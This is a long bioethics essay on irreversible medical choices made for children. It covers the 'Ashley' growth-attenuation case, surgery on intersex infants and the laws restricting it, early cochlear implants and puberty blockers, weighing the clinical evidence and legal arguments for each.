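In 2004, a Seattle surgeon removed Ashley's womb as part of a plan to keep her small for life. Her parents wanted to keep caring for her at home and feared they wouldn't manage once she had an adult's body. At their request, the surgeon also removed her breast buds, the small discs of tissue from which breasts grow, and Daniel Gunther, a hormone specialist, then gave her high doses of oestrogen to stop her growing. Doctors call the hormone treatment growth attenuation. Gunther and Douglas Diekema, the ethicist who advised on the case, later proposed it for other children.

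Gunther and Diekema (2006), in *Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability*, describe a girl who seemed healthy at birth. After her first month she developed floppy muscles, trouble feeding and involuntary movements. Doctors diagnosed static encephalopathy, brain damage that does not get worse, but never found a cause. At six she could not sit up, walk or speak, and she was fed through a tube. She smiled and made sounds when people were affectionate with her. Her specialists agreed that she would never improve significantly.

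She had also started puberty early. In six months she had grown from average length for her age to longer than three-quarters of girls, and her parents began to worry that her care would end up "in the hands of strangers".

### Oestrogen and surgery

A child's long bones lengthen at the growth plates, bands of cartilage near their ends. The oestrogen of normal puberty speeds growth up for a while, but it also matures the plates until they turn to bone and growth stops. Very high doses mature the plates while slowing growth, so the child stops growing early and stays short. Ashley absorbed 400 micrograms of oestrogen a day through her skin. After just over a year she had almost finished growing, without complications. The main danger was a blood clot. Doctors had reported one mild clot among more than 700 tall teenage girls who took oestrogen to limit their height, but those girls could walk,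 and people who cannot are more prone to clots.

The paper did not mention the breast surgery. Ashley's parents described it in January 2007, when they published their own account online.

| | Main reasons given | What Ashley lost | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dose oestrogen | Easier to lift, move and keep at home | Adult height | Hoists and paid carers |
| Removal of the womb | No periods, pregnancy or womb cancer, and no bleeding caused by the oestrogen | The ability to bear a child | Other hormones to control bleeding |
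| Removal of the breast buds | Comfort, and a family history of breast cancer | Breasts | Operating later if her breasts caused trouble |

Part of the reason for Ashley's hysterectomy was the oestrogen treatment itself. High-dose oestrogen makes the womb bleed, and the second hormone that doctors would normally add to control the bleeding may raise the risk of clots. Choosing one permanent intervention therefore gave her guardians more reason to choose another.

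### The missing court order

The hospital's ethics committee met in May 2004 and agreed that the likely benefit to Ashley outweighed the risks. In *Ashley Revisited*, a June 2026 editorial, Diekema recalls that the members discussed each of the three requests separately, and that one member used a wheelchair and had lifts at home. The committee told the parents that it could not decide whether the sterilisation was legal, and advised them to hire a lawyer and obtain a court review.

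Carlson and Dorfman, two lawyers at the state's federally mandated disability watchdog, investigated the case in *Investigative Report Regarding the “Ashley Treatment”* (2007). They found that the parents' lawyer had written to Ashley's father that the parents needed no court order, because sterilisation was not the only purpose of the treatment. The father passed the letter to the doctors. The surgeon mistook it for the court review, checked with the hospital's medical director, and operated. Nobody had obtained any other legal opinion, and nobody represented Ashley.

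Carlson and Dorfman found that the hysterectomy broke Washington law, since the state's supreme court had ruled in 1980 that parents cannot consent to a child's sterilisation without a court's approval. The parents' lawyer had argued that Ashley's case was different because the girl in an earlier case could talk and could understand how hard it is to raise a child. The investigators replied that a more severe disability does not reduce a ward's legal protection. That must be right, because a girl who cannot object has a greater need for someone to do it for her. But the 1980 test may not have suited Ashley. It requires a judge to consider whether the girl is likely to have sex and whether milder contraception would work, whereas Ashley's parents mostly wanted to spare her discomfort. A judge who applied the test strictly would probably have refused without weighing their main reason.

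Lantos argues in *It's Not the Growth Attenuation, It's the Sterilization!* that the major error was relying on an ethics committee when the law required a judge. Carlson and Dorfman argue that the hormones and the breast surgery, which are just as permanent, should also require court approval. No statute or ruling required that, but the hospital agreed to it. It also agreed to have its computers block the scheduling of such surgery without a court order and its pharmacy check prescriptions for high doses of hormones.

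### What a forecast at six can support

The case for treatment is that a smaller girl is easier to lift, so her family will move her more often and take her to more places. This gives her company and stimulation and prevents some medical complications. Her family may also be able to keep her at home for longer. According to Gunther and Diekema, she gives up very little, because height helps adults find work, partners and social standing, and she will never look for any of these or want to have a child.

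All of this depends on a forecast for the rest of Ashley's life. The forecast had good support, since she had made no progress beyond infancy in six years and several specialists had examined her. But they knew of no cause for her condition, so they could not consult the known course of a particular disease. Most tests of understanding also require speech or movement, and Ashley had little of either. AAIDD's *Growth Attenuation*, a 2026 statement by the main American professional association for intellectual disability, objects that doctors can grossly underestimate children with severe motor impairments. Diekema now accepts that the usual assumption about people who cannot express themselves may need rethinking as new assessment tools appear.

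A mistake about how much Ashley understands would weaken some arguments for the treatment more than others. If she understood as much as a four-year-old, she still could not decide about motherhood or raise a baby, but she could notice that strangers talk to her as if she were an infant, and she might mind. So even a fairly large error would leave the argument about childbearing intact, but it would undermine the argument that her size cannot hurt her socially. Errors also add up across patients. If doctors forecast correctly for 99 children in every 100, treating 300 would lead to about three permanent mistakes.

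Waiting would have made the forecast more reliable but the oestrogen less effective. Oestrogen limits growth only while the growth plates are open, and it works best in young children. By sixteen, when a judge might have felt surer about Ashley, she would have had almost no growth left to prevent. This deadline applied much less to the surgery. The doctors could also have stopped the oestrogen partway through and left her some of her remaining growth, but they could not have partly undone the hysterectomy.

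### When a carer's benefit is also the ward's

Gunther and Diekema acknowledge that making Ashley easier to lift seems to benefit her caregivers, but argue that it also benefits her, and that her interests and her parents' do not seem to conflict. Her parents deny that they wanted to make their own work easier. They say that discomfort and boredom are her biggest challenges, and that a smaller body lets them include her in meals, car trips and cuddles.

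A benefit to a carer can also be a benefit to the ward. A father with a ruined back can't take his daughter to the beach, so even Dwyer's strict fiduciary would take his back into account. But one can describe almost anything that helps a carer in this way. A nurse who sedates a noisy patient could say he benefits because she will be calmer with him afterwards. King counted DE's parents' relief as something DE would want, but nobody can do the same for Ashley, because nobody knows whether she has any idea that her parents worry.

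One way to separate the ward's benefit from the carers' is to imagine giving the carers the same relief by other means. If a hoist and a night nurse would leave the parents as rested, and Ashley as often at the table, then paying for those would achieve the same result without altering her body. The treatment might still offer her something more, since a child may well prefer her mother's arms to a sling. Another way is to look for gains in the ward's own life, such as more outings, fewer pressure sores or fewer hours alone. If her parents are less tired but her days are unchanged, only they have benefited. A guardian could record all of this before and after treatment.

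The source of the threatened harm also matters. DE's carers had restricted his freedom themselves, whereas Ashley's parents would grow older and weaker however devoted they were, so their reason is less open to abuse. But it has a time limit, because Ashley will probably outlive them, and a permanent change should still be worth having under later carers. A light body would still make it easier for a paid carer to move her, but her mother would no longer be there to carry her.

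By these standards, there is a serious case that the hormones were for Ashley's good, and a weaker one for the breast surgery. Two of the reasons for the surgery concern her own welfare. Her parents expected breasts to be uncomfortable for her, though they acted before she had felt any discomfort. Patient Care's *Disabled Child's Parents Defend Growth-Retarding Therapy* gives the purpose as preventing familial breast cancer, though that danger was decades away. The first version of the parents' website added that large breasts could "sexualize" her towards a carer and invite abuse. That is a reason to supervise carers, since surgery would not stop an abuser, just as it would not have in the Australian vasectomy case.

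### Hoists and paid help

Many disability advocates think the family had a less restrictive alternative. AAIDD calls growth attenuation an inappropriate medical answer to a social problem and wants governments to fund support at home instead. Part of the parents' reply is that they did not want to move Ashley by machine or hand her to employees, however good. Gunther and Diekema likewise value contact "without the need for hoisting apparatus".

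The reply is strongest on outings, since a ceiling hoist in a bedroom doesn't help at a grandmother's house. It is weaker in the long run. Medical Xpress (2007) gave Ashley's expected adult size as about 4 feet 5 inches (135 cm) and 75 pounds (34 kg), and a 70-year-old parent will struggle to carry someone that heavy. Treatment postpones the need for a hoist and a paid carer, perhaps by decades, but may not remove it.

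Guardians also have to decide what to do when better home care isn't available. Ashley's growth plates would have closed long before any legislature paid for it, and it would be hard on her to withhold a useful treatment because she should have been offered something else. Advocates can answer that every such treatment reduces the pressure on legislatures to fund better care. Both points seem right, but the first applies to guardians and the second to legislators, who shouldn't treat surgery on children as a reason not to pay for that care.

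### Dignity without a future choice

Feinberg's right to an open future does not protect a child who will never be able to choose, so Ashley's critics have needed other grounds. Carlson and Dorfman call the treatment discriminatory because nobody would have sought it for a child without a disability. But that is also true of her feeding tube, so the treatment is discriminatory only if it does not serve a need that her disability creates. The objection therefore depends on whether she benefits.

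The objection from dignity is meant to hold even if Ashley benefits. It says that a person who has lived for thirty years should have an adult's body, and that keeping her child-sized treats her as less than a full human being. Gunther and Diekema thought that "infantilization" could hardly harm someone with an infant's understanding, and that a small body might even lead people to treat her more suitably. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 2007 that nobody calls three-month-old babies dignified, and that growing bigger at the same mental level would not change this.

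These replies are too quick. Hospital staff who dress up an unconscious patient as a joke wrong him even though he will never find out, so the fact that Ashley does not notice cannot settle whether she was wronged. But her parents, unlike those staff, plainly did not act out of contempt. It is also hard to call her resulting height degrading without implying something insulting about other adults who are 4 feet 5.

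Anne McDonald, an Australian writer with cerebral palsy, was the size of a four-year-old at eighteen. The watchdog, now called Disability Rights Washington, quotes her on being infantilised for her size: "I don't recommend it." Doctors had once judged McDonald, like Ashley, to be profoundly intellectually disabled. The words may not have been her own, because she communicated with a helper supporting her arm, a method that has done badly in controlled tests. If they were hers, the doctors had misjudged her, and if Ashley's doctors made the same mistake, Ashley's size would matter to her.

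Perhaps all that remains of the dignity objection is the worry that if doctors are allowed to reshape a person to fit the available care, everyone who depends on care has some reason to be afraid. This worry concerns other disabled people more than Ashley, so it matters more to what the law should allow than to what her guardians owed her. Ashley's own right to bodily integrity still requires a strong reason for each procedure and good evidence for it.

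### Several hundred children since

In 2010 a Seattle working group that included Diekema looked for a compromise on the hormone treatment. The Hastings Center's *Recommendations Issued on Controversial “Ashley” Procedure for Disabled Children* (2010) announced its proposals. Most members thought growth attenuation could be acceptable for a child with profound cognitive disability who would never walk, because parents already make comparable decisions on which reasonable people differ. They asked for eligibility criteria and ethics review in addition to a parent's request. Some members would not endorse the treatment even with these safeguards, and the group remained divided over how far to defer to parents. The group also wanted doctors to register and study the cases. In The Hastings Center's *Attenuated Thoughts*, an advocate for children harmed by normalising treatments expressed relief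 at this proposal.

The evidence on height is limited. In tall girls, oestrogen reduced adult height by 2 to 10 cm, but most of them started treatment when they had nearly finished growing. *Looking back in time*, a paper on the long-term effects of that treatment, notes that nobody ran a randomised trial and that predictions of adult height are prone to error. Gunther and Diekema speculated that a boy who started at five might end up as much as 60 cm shorter. Ashley's height reduction is estimated at about 13 inches (33 cm), according to a *New York Times Magazine* article by Genevieve Field that Special Kids reposted. That figure is uncertain because early puberty would have shortened her somewhat anyway.

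Field also met Ricky Preslar, who took oestrogen from the age of four until he was nearly seven. He was 42 inches (107 cm) tall, partly because of his genes and other illnesses. In New Zealand, Charley Hooper's parents asked for the treatment when she was six. Biblical Recorder's *Should parents stunt growth of disabled children* reports that she will stay at 4 feet 3 inches (130 cm) and her parents say her life is better for it.

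Diekema believes that doctors have treated at least several hundred children. Publicity and legal threats led some hospitals, including his own, to stop offering growth attenuation, while others continued quietly, so researchers lost the chance to follow the patients. AAIDD knows of no study that has tracked complications, wellbeing or any other long-term outcome. It considers this a reason not to use the treatment, while Diekema regrets that the controversy prevented the research. After twenty years, the evidence on whether treated children go out more or live with their families longer still comes mostly from parents.

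Ashley is now 28 and lives with her parents. They say that she is thriving and that they are grateful they can carry her from place to place. This is decent evidence that she got one of the benefits they had in mind, but we can't compare her life with the one she would have had at full height, with a hoist and paid help.

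## Genital surgery on infants

Ashley's doctors expected that she would never be able to choose for herself. Most babies with unusual genitals will be able to choose, some by their early teens, yet surgeons have often operated on them before age two.

These babies have variations of sex characteristics, meaning that their chromosomes, hormones, sex glands or genitals differ from what doctors consider typical of girls or boys. Many people with such variations call themselves intersex, while doctors tend to call the variations disorders (or differences) of sex development. A common estimate is that 1.7 per cent of babies have one, but this includes many conditions that nobody notices until puberty or a fertility test. In the debate recorded in the Parliament of Victoria's *Health Safeguards for People Born with Variations in Sex Characteristics Bill 2025* (2026), an opposition politician said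 that up to 1,500 babies a year are born with a variation in the Australian state. Only 60 to 120 cases a year in the state involve the uncommon variations that call for an individual treatment plan.

Much of the dispute concerns two conditions, congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) and hypospadias. In CAH, the adrenal glands make too much male hormone before birth. A girl with CAH has ovaries and a womb, but she may be born with a large clitoris, fused labia and a vagina that joins the urethra inside her body. A boy with hypospadias has a urethra that opens on the underside of his penis, sometimes as far back as the scrotum.

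### Health, appearance and the cases between

A baby whose urethra has no opening needs surgery to let the urine out, and nobody proposes waiting. Many girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) lose so much salt that they would die within weeks without medicine, but genital surgery does not treat the salt loss. Surgery to reduce a girl's clitoris changes how her genitals look and does not protect her from any illness.

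Other operations are harder to classify. Surgeons separate a joined vagina and urethra partly to prevent infections and partly so that menstrual blood can escape, but a one-year-old will not menstruate for another decade. Severe hypospadias can bend the penis, which may later make sex difficult. It can also make a boy sit down to urinate, though standing is largely a custom. Lux's *Legal protections* cites a 2024 systematic review which found that surgeons' reasons were mostly about appearance or the assigned sex, and that their functional arguments were vague.

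Surgeons also combine procedures. At one German hospital, they usually reposition the vagina, reduce the clitoris and reshape the labia of a girl with CAH in a single operation. A medical reason for repositioning the vagina can then seem to justify the other two procedures, much as Ashley's hormone treatment became a reason to remove her womb.

### John Money, David Reimer and the Chicago statement

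Early surgery became routine because of a theory about upbringing. In the 1950s, the psychologist John Money and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins reported that most intersex people identified with the sex in which their parents had raised them, whatever their chromosomes. Money concluded that upbringing in about the first two years largely fixes a child's gender identity, and that parents would raise a child consistently as one sex only if the genitals looked typical of that sex. Doctors therefore chose a sex quickly, operated early and often hid the diagnosis from the patient. They assigned many boys with a very small penis to be raised as girls, because surgeons found it easier to construct a vulva than a penis.

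Money's most famous case was a boy without an intersex variation. In 1966 a doctor in Winnipeg destroyed eight-month-old Bruce Reimer's penis during a circumcision. On Money's advice, surgeons removed the boy's testicles before he was two, and his parents raised him as a girl, Brenda. Money reported that Brenda was developing well as a girl, but she was deeply unhappy. At fourteen, after learning that he had been born a boy, Reimer began living as one and took the name David. Milton Diamond and Keith Sigmundson published the real outcome in 1997. Reimer killed himself in 2004, aged 38.

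The case discredited Money, but it is weak evidence about upbringing because Reimer had already lived as a boy for well over a year and had an identical twin brother for comparison. In 1998 Susan Bradley and colleagues described another boy who lost his penis in infancy, was raised as a girl from seven months, and was still living as a woman at 26. William Reiner and John Gearhart provided better evidence in 2004, when they reported on 16 genetic males with cloacal exstrophy, a severe malformation of the lower abdomen. Doctors had assigned 14 of them as girls, and eight of those later declared themselves male. Five were living as female. So doctors can't count on upbringing to produce the identity they chose, though some children do grow up with it.

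Meanwhile, former patients had begun to object. *Intersex Awareness Day 2026* (Travis, Garland and colleagues, 2026) dates the first public protest by intersex people to 26 October 1996. About fifty specialists met in Chicago in 2005 and published a consensus statement the following year. They wanted doctors to be honest with patients, to reserve clitoral surgery for the more severe cases and to put function before appearance. They acknowledged that systematic evidence was lacking for the widespread belief that early cosmetic surgery relieves parents' distress and helps them bond with the baby, but they left the decision to parents. Germany's first interdisciplinary guideline went further and recommended postponing certain operations until the patient could choose, unless life or bodily function was at stake.

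### What the outcome studies can show

No randomised trial has compared early surgery with waiting. In 2001 Sarah Creighton and colleagues examined 44 adolescents who had undergone feminising surgery as children. They judged the appearance poor in 18, and 43 of the 44 needed further treatment for appearance, tampon use or intercourse. Of 26 reconstructions planned as a single operation, 23 required more major surgery. Specialist clinics probably see more of the bad results, but a failure rate that high is hard to explain by selection alone.

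In 2003, Catherine Minto and colleagues compared 18 sexually active women with intersex conditions who had had clitoral surgery with 10 who had not. Seven of the 18 could not reach orgasm, compared with none of the 10. The groups were tiny, and the women may have differed in other ways, including how unusual their genitals were to begin with. Surgeons reply that they now preserve the nerves, which may well improve results. But it takes about twenty years to find out how surgery on an infant affects her sex life, and by then surgeons will have changed the technique again.

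The research on hypospadias has a similar gap. Lux reports that people with repaired hypospadias have more trouble with erections and orgasm than people without a variation, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of surgery from that of the condition. In 2014 Bruce Schlomer and colleagues advertised a survey on social media and found 52 men who reported untreated hypospadias. These men reported more penile curvature and more difficulty with intercourse than other men, especially when the hypospadias was severe. This gives some support to repairing severe cases, but it isn't evidence about whether to do so at age one or at sixteen.

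The chance that a child will reject the assigned sex depends heavily on the diagnosis. In a 2005 review by Arianne Dessens and colleagues, 13 of 250 people with XX chromosomes and congenital adrenal hyperplasia who were raised as girls had serious problems with their gender identity. A genetically male baby with 5-alpha-reductase deficiency can look female until puberty. Reviewers found that more than half of people with this condition who were raised as girls later lived as men, so feminising surgery on a baby who has it is more likely than not to be a mistake.

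Patients disagree about early surgery. Elena Bennecke and colleagues (2021) questioned 459 people aged 16 or over at 14 European clinics. Two-thirds of those with CAH thought infancy or childhood was the right time for genital surgery, and 12 per cent thought they would have been better off without any while growing up. The memorandum to the Council of Europe's *Equal Rights for Intersex Persons* (2025) cites a different survey, in which 57 per cent of intersex respondents reported having surgery without their own informed consent or their parents' authorisation.

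Each survey probably missed some of the people who would have answered differently. A woman who blames her doctors is likely to avoid their clinic, while a woman with CAH who is content with her surgery may never call herself intersex. People who had had early surgery were also more likely to approve of it, perhaps because it went well or because they had known nothing else. The clinic survey is still serious evidence against the assumption that most patients regret their operations.

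Parents and doctors most need a study of children who grew up without surgery. In 2017 Pierre Bougnères and colleagues described seven girls with CAH whose parents had agreed to delay surgery. Neither the girls nor their parents expressed significant concern about the girls' genitals, but the oldest was only eight, and comparison with other girls matters more in adolescence.

### Complete androgen insensitivity

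The case for waiting is unusually clear in complete androgen insensitivity. A girl with this condition has XY chromosomes and internal testes, but her cells cannot respond to male hormones, so she looks female from birth and nearly always grows up as a woman. Doctors used to remove the testes in childhood because of the risk of cancer.

The chance of a malignant tumour before puberty is only about 1 per cent. Her body also converts testosterone from the testes into oestrogen, so she develops breasts without medication. Removing the testes early from 100 girls would prevent roughly one childhood tumour and leave all 100 dependent on hormone treatment. If surgeons wait, each girl can go through puberty and then decide whether to accept the risk of a tumour in adulthood. Estimates of that risk range from a few per cent to about 15 per cent, but they are unreliable because so few women have kept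 their testes.

The same reasoning can support early surgery for children with a Y chromosome whose sex glands never formed properly and lie in the abdomen. These glands have a tumour risk of roughly 15 to 35 per cent, can become cancerous in childhood, and usually produce few useful hormones. Lux lists the removal of sex glands among operations that address no danger to life, which is fair for androgen insensitivity but too sweeping for these children.

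### The dispute over early surgery

Intersex organisations argue that if an operation can wait, only the patient should decide whether to have it. Thea Hillman, who has congenital adrenal hyperplasia, underwent invasive genital examinations for years as a child. In *I'm intersex. Here's how anti-trans laws are harming people like me* (2026), she objects that American laws against transgender care for minors often exempt surgery on intersex children. If a legislature thinks a sixteen-year-old is too young to choose an operation, it has little reason to let others choose one for a baby.

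The clinicians' best argument is that waiting also harms some children. *Short-Term Impact of Newly Imposed Legal Restriction on DSD Surgery in Children* (Schäfer, Schwab-Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024) argues that surgeons should repair severe hypospadias early enough to correct complications before 18 months. It also wrongly describes early repair in CAH as universally accepted, although the German guideline recommended deferral. But the guideline's CAH patient group dissented from it. The group regards CAH as a metabolic disorder in girls whose sex is not in doubt, and called the planned German law a "pretention of protection".

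Parents who favour early surgery often fear teasing, which is a good reason in some other cases. It helps justify repairing the cleft lip in Mazor's example. But Mazor considers it morally problematic to operate on an East Asian child's eyelids to avoid racism, and genital surgery seems closer to that case. Everyone a child meets would see a cleft lip, but her family can keep her genitals fairly private. Few people regret having a cleft lip repaired, and surgery to reduce the clitoris may also impair sexual sensation.

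Early surgery and waiting can both do harm. A woman who wishes she had had surgery as a baby can still have the operation, but she cannot get a different childhood, and she will remember an operation at fifteen. Tissue removed in infancy, however, cannot be restored if she comes to regret the surgery. Feinberg's argument applies fully to these children because most of them will be able to choose for themselves later. Surgeons who want to operate early for the sake of appearance alone should therefore have to show that an unaltered childhood is bad for a girl, and so far they have very little evidence that it is. The case for early surgery is stronger in severe hypospadias, where function is also at stake.

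### Laws that make surgery wait

Malta passed the first law of this kind. Under its Article 14 (OII Europe, *Gender Identity, Gender Expression and Sex Characteristics Act (Malta 2015)*), the test is whether a treatment can wait until the child can consent. The German provision that the Bundestag (2021) adopted uses the treatment's purpose as the test instead. Victoria's upper house passed the state's bill in February 2026 by 24 votes to 15, according to Star Observer's *New Laws Protecting Intersex People From Unnecessary Medical Procedures Pass In Victoria*. The table gives the bill's terms as the health minister introduced them to the Parliament of Victoria in December 2025.

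| | Malta | Germany | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must wait | Any treatment of sex characteristics that can be deferred until the child can consent | Treatment solely to make the child look male or female | Treatment that changes sex characteristics, unless urgent or part of an approved plan |
| Exceptions | "Exceptional circumstances" | Operations with another reason that cannot wait for the child's own decision | Treatment needed to prevent significant physical or psychological harm, if no equally effective option leaves the child more choice |
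| Who approves | Parents and an interdisciplinary team | Parents and a family court, except in emergencies | Parents and an independent panel |
| Social reasons | Unlawful without the child's consent | Not enough on their own | The panel must disregard the risk of stigma or discrimination |

The word "solely" weakens the German law, because a surgeon can usually name a second purpose. The court must also presume that an operation is in the child's best interests if an interdisciplinary commission supports it. The treating doctor sits on that commission, and an adult with a similar variation advises it only if the parents ask. In one case criticised by the intersex organisations OII Germany and OII Europe, the commission based its support partly on the child's joined urethra and vagina.

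Schäfer and colleagues compared 20 children their hospital had operated on before the law with 15 who came afterwards. One of the later families decided against surgery, and the courts approved the other 14 operations. The average age at surgery rose from 15.1 to 20.1 months, but the median rose by less than two months, so a few long delays account for much of the increase in the average. The surgeons worry that delay could harm children but did not measure any harm. Surgery still took place in infancy after the law, and no child in the study was old enough to decide.

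In an interview with Ellerton (2026, *OII Germany*), a board member of that organisation described a larger Flensburg University study of 40 court decisions, which showed the same pattern. The commissions had supported surgery in every case, and the judges had followed their advice. At least 19 of the children were under three. Families with weak cases may never have applied, as with sterilisation in Australia, but a review that never refuses anyone offers children little protection.

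Victoria's test is harder to satisfy, and a doctor who knowingly or recklessly breaks the rules could face up to two years in prison. AMA Victoria, the state's medical association, reported that its members disagree about the law and many clinicians worry about the threat of prison. It also noted that some operations are time-sensitive without being urgent. The bill partly addresses this concern by letting the panel approve general plans in advance for common treatments. Opposition politicians wanted hypospadias left out altogether.

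The Council of Europe's recommendation, which member governments adopted in October 2025, is stricter but not binding. It would postpone every intervention on a child's sex characteristics unless a sufficiently mature minor explicitly asks for treatment, or there is an imminent threat to life or of serious damage to physical health. When the reason is an imminent threat, surgeons may do only the minimum. Read literally, "imminent" might forbid removing abdominal sex glands with a 30 per cent chance of cancer until a tumour was close. Malta's test of whether the treatment can wait would work better for that child.

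The recommendation extends a similar rule to adults with a lasting incapacity, who could have non-emergency treatment only if they asked for it. For someone who can never ask, postponing treatment amounts to a permanent ban, much like the one La Forest imposed on non-therapeutic sterilisation.

Six of the Council's 46 member states had restricted these interventions by law when it adopted the recommendation: Germany, Greece, Iceland, Malta, Portugal and Spain. Travis and colleagues note that the British government released a report on the lives of people with these variations in the summer of 2026, after shelving it for seven years. In the United States, some hospitals have restricted the interventions without a law requiring it. Boston Children's Hospital announced in 2020 that it would no longer reduce a clitoris or construct a vagina in patients too young to take part in the decision,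 unless their physical health was at risk. The announcement did not cover surgery for hypospadias. Hillman thinks things "aren't a whole lot better than they were in 1996".

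## Cochlear implants and puberty suppression: when waiting also closes options

A surgeon who leaves an intersex baby's genitals alone can usually operate years later if the patient asks, but some treatments work only at a certain age. Ashley's doctors could limit her height only while her bones were still lengthening, so a family that put off the decision until she was grown would in effect have decided against treatment. Such a delay is an irreversible omission, in which the ward permanently loses an option because nobody acted. In the worked example of option value, a guardian who waited could still operate later at a somewhat higher cost, but here the treatment stops working if the guardian waits too long.

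Parents of deaf babies face such a deadline, and so do adolescents who want to stop their puberty.

### Hearing in time to learn speech

A cochlear implant does part of the ear's work by stimulating the auditory nerve directly. A processor worn on the head turns sound into electrical signals and sends them through the skin to a string of electrodes that a surgeon has threaded into the cochlea, the coiled organ of hearing. The result is cruder than natural hearing, and the wearer has to learn to make sense of it.

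Young children learn this far better than adults who were born deaf, because hearing has a sensitive period, a stretch of development when the brain needs a certain kind of input to organise itself normally. In 2002 Anu Sharma and colleagues measured how quickly the brain's hearing areas responded to a speech sound in 104 children who were born deaf and later received implants. Children who got the device by about age three and a half had response times normal for their age within six months, while those who got it after seven generally did not. Adults born deaf who receive an implant often learn to notice sounds, but few learn to follow speech without lip-reading.

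John Niparko and colleagues published the best-known study of language outcomes in 2010. They followed 188 children who received cochlear implants before the age of five at six American centres, along with 97 hearing children, for three years after the implant surgeries. The implanted children's comprehension scores rose by 10.4 points a year, compared with the 5.4 predicted from their progress before surgery. Their expression scores rose by 8.4 points a year, compared with a predicted 5.8. For each year younger a child was at surgery, both scores rose about one point a year faster. After three years, the implanted children still scored lower on average than hearing children of their age.

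These children were not randomly assigned to early or late surgery. Families who noticed the deafness sooner may also have talked more with their children, and Niparko and colleagues found that children progressed faster when their parents were more responsive and better off. Newer Australian studies make it less likely that such family differences explain the whole gap. Shani Dettman and colleagues (2016) compared 403 implanted children and found the best speech and language in those who had surgery before their first birthday. Teresa Ching and colleagues (2017) tested about 350 deaf and hard-of-hearing five-year-olds from states that had introduced newborn hearing screening at different times, so a child's age at treatment depended partly on where the family lived. Earlier treatment was still associated with better language, most strongly for the children with the least hearing.

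The operation can also do permanent harm, because inserting the electrodes can destroy hair cells that still work, and taking the implant out doesn't bring them back. A profoundly deaf baby has little natural hearing to lose, but a child who hears low notes fairly well may lose useful hearing. Thinner electrodes now preserve some of this hearing in many patients, though it can fade afterwards. Some children also learn little speech however early they get the implant, and doctors can't reliably identify them in advance.

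### The Deaf community's objection

Many deaf people who sign call themselves Deaf, with a capital letter, to show that they belong to a community with its own language and history. In 1991 the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the national regulator's decision to approve implants for children. The philosopher Robert Crouch defended a similar position in 1997. On this view, a deaf child who grows up signing lacks nothing that a good life requires and can ask for an implant when she is older, and surgeons who implant her treat belonging to a minority as a disease. Some Deaf people also fear that their community will die out if nearly every deaf child receives an implant. In 2000 the association accepted implants as one choice among several.

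Many Deaf people live good lives, so that part of the argument is sound. The suggestion that the child can decide later is mistaken, because she could still choose an implant at eighteen, but it would be unlikely to give her the fluent speech that an earlier one might have. The fear for the community's survival is reasonable, but it concerns other people's interests, and a guardian who owes loyalty to the child can't give it much weight. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so most are not born into a signing family that an implant would take them away from.

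Still, the objection is right about a mistake many clinics used to make, which was to advise parents to avoid sign language for fear that it would distract the child from speech. This made the child's whole development depend on the implant, because the brain's most important time limit is for learning a first language, spoken or signed. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues showed this in 2002 by testing deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language late. Those who had heard and spoken English before losing their hearing learned to sign well, while those who had had little language of any kind in early childhood did much worse. A child who gets neither clear speech nor sign in her first years may never become fully fluent in either.

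Teaching sign from infancy protects against that and leaves the Deaf community open to her. It is unclear whether signing hinders spoken language. In 2017 Ann Geers and colleagues followed 97 implanted children and found that over 70 per cent of those whose families did not sign reached age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39 per cent of those exposed to sign for three years or more. But parents whose child is struggling with speech have more reason to keep signing, and many hearing parents sign poorly. Kathryn Davidson and colleagues (2014) studied five implanted children who had signed from birth with Deaf parents, and their spoken English matched that of hearing children from signing families. Five children are too few to settle the question, but they show that early, fluent signing need not prevent good speech. An early implant together with early sign therefore seems to leave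 her the most options, provided her parents actually learn to sign.

Gene therapy gives a small group of families a further reason to think before choosing a cochlear implant. Hair cells need the protein otoferlin to pass signals to the auditory nerve, and children who inherit two faulty copies of its gene are deaf although their hair cells are otherwise intact. Surgeons can inject a virus carrying a working copy into the cochlea. In the first published trial, from Shanghai, five of six children gained hearing. In 2025 Vassili Valayannopoulos and colleagues reported that, of 12 patients given a treatment from the company Regeneron, nine passed the trial's threshold for improved hearing within 24 weeks and three reached normal levels. Regeneron used these results to seek approval in the United States. The Shanghai team treated its first patient in late 2022, so nobody yet knows whether the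 hearing lasts into adulthood.

An implant may destroy the hair cells that otoferlin gene therapy depends on, so parents should have a deaf baby's genes tested before surgery. If the cause is a fault in the otoferlin gene, they could implant one ear and keep the other for gene therapy. But otoferlin accounts for only a few per cent of inherited deafness. For most deaf babies no such treatment exists, and parents who waited for one would use up the years in which the child could learn to talk.

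### What puberty blockers do

In the second case, the ward can usually speak for herself. Some young people feel a lasting mismatch between their gender and their sex, which doctors call gender incongruence. Many are distressed by it, and doctors call this distress gender dysphoria. For these patients, puberty brings unwanted changes on a fixed timetable.

Puberty normally starts when the brain sends pulses of a hormone to the pituitary gland, which then prompts the ovaries or testes to make sex hormones. Puberty blockers are artificial versions of the brain's hormone. A steady supply makes the pituitary stop responding, which halts puberty. The drugs have been licensed since 1986 for children whose puberty begins abnormally early. Children with gender dysphoria can start them at the first visible signs of puberty, sometimes at age nine.

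The clinicians who introduced puberty suppression for gender dysphoria described it as a pause, in which a child could think without her body changing. *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*, an essay by Sarah Jorgensen and two colleagues, traces the phrase "fully reversible" to the treatment's first proponents, who cited no evidence for it. Whether "pause" is a fair word depends partly on whether the body's development catches up after treatment stops.

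The evidence on how puberty suppression affects bones is patchy. King's College London's *Puberty Suppression and Transitional Healthcare with Adaptive Youth Services (PATHWAYS)* (2026), the protocol for a British trial, reports that treated adolescents do not usually lose bone density but gain much less than their peers. According to the protocol, they catch up almost completely after long treatment with oestrogen or testosterone. Jorgensen and colleagues read most of the studies as showing incomplete catch-up, and add that starting suppression early in puberty can change the shape of the hip.

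Fertility should return when a patient stops taking puberty blockers. Girls treated for early puberty typically start or resume their periods about a year after stopping. But King's College London found no published study of patients who took blockers for years because of gender incongruence and then stopped without taking other hormones. These are the only patients for whom the treatment would have been a pause. There are so few of them that the claim that blockers are reversible is based mostly on children treated for early puberty.

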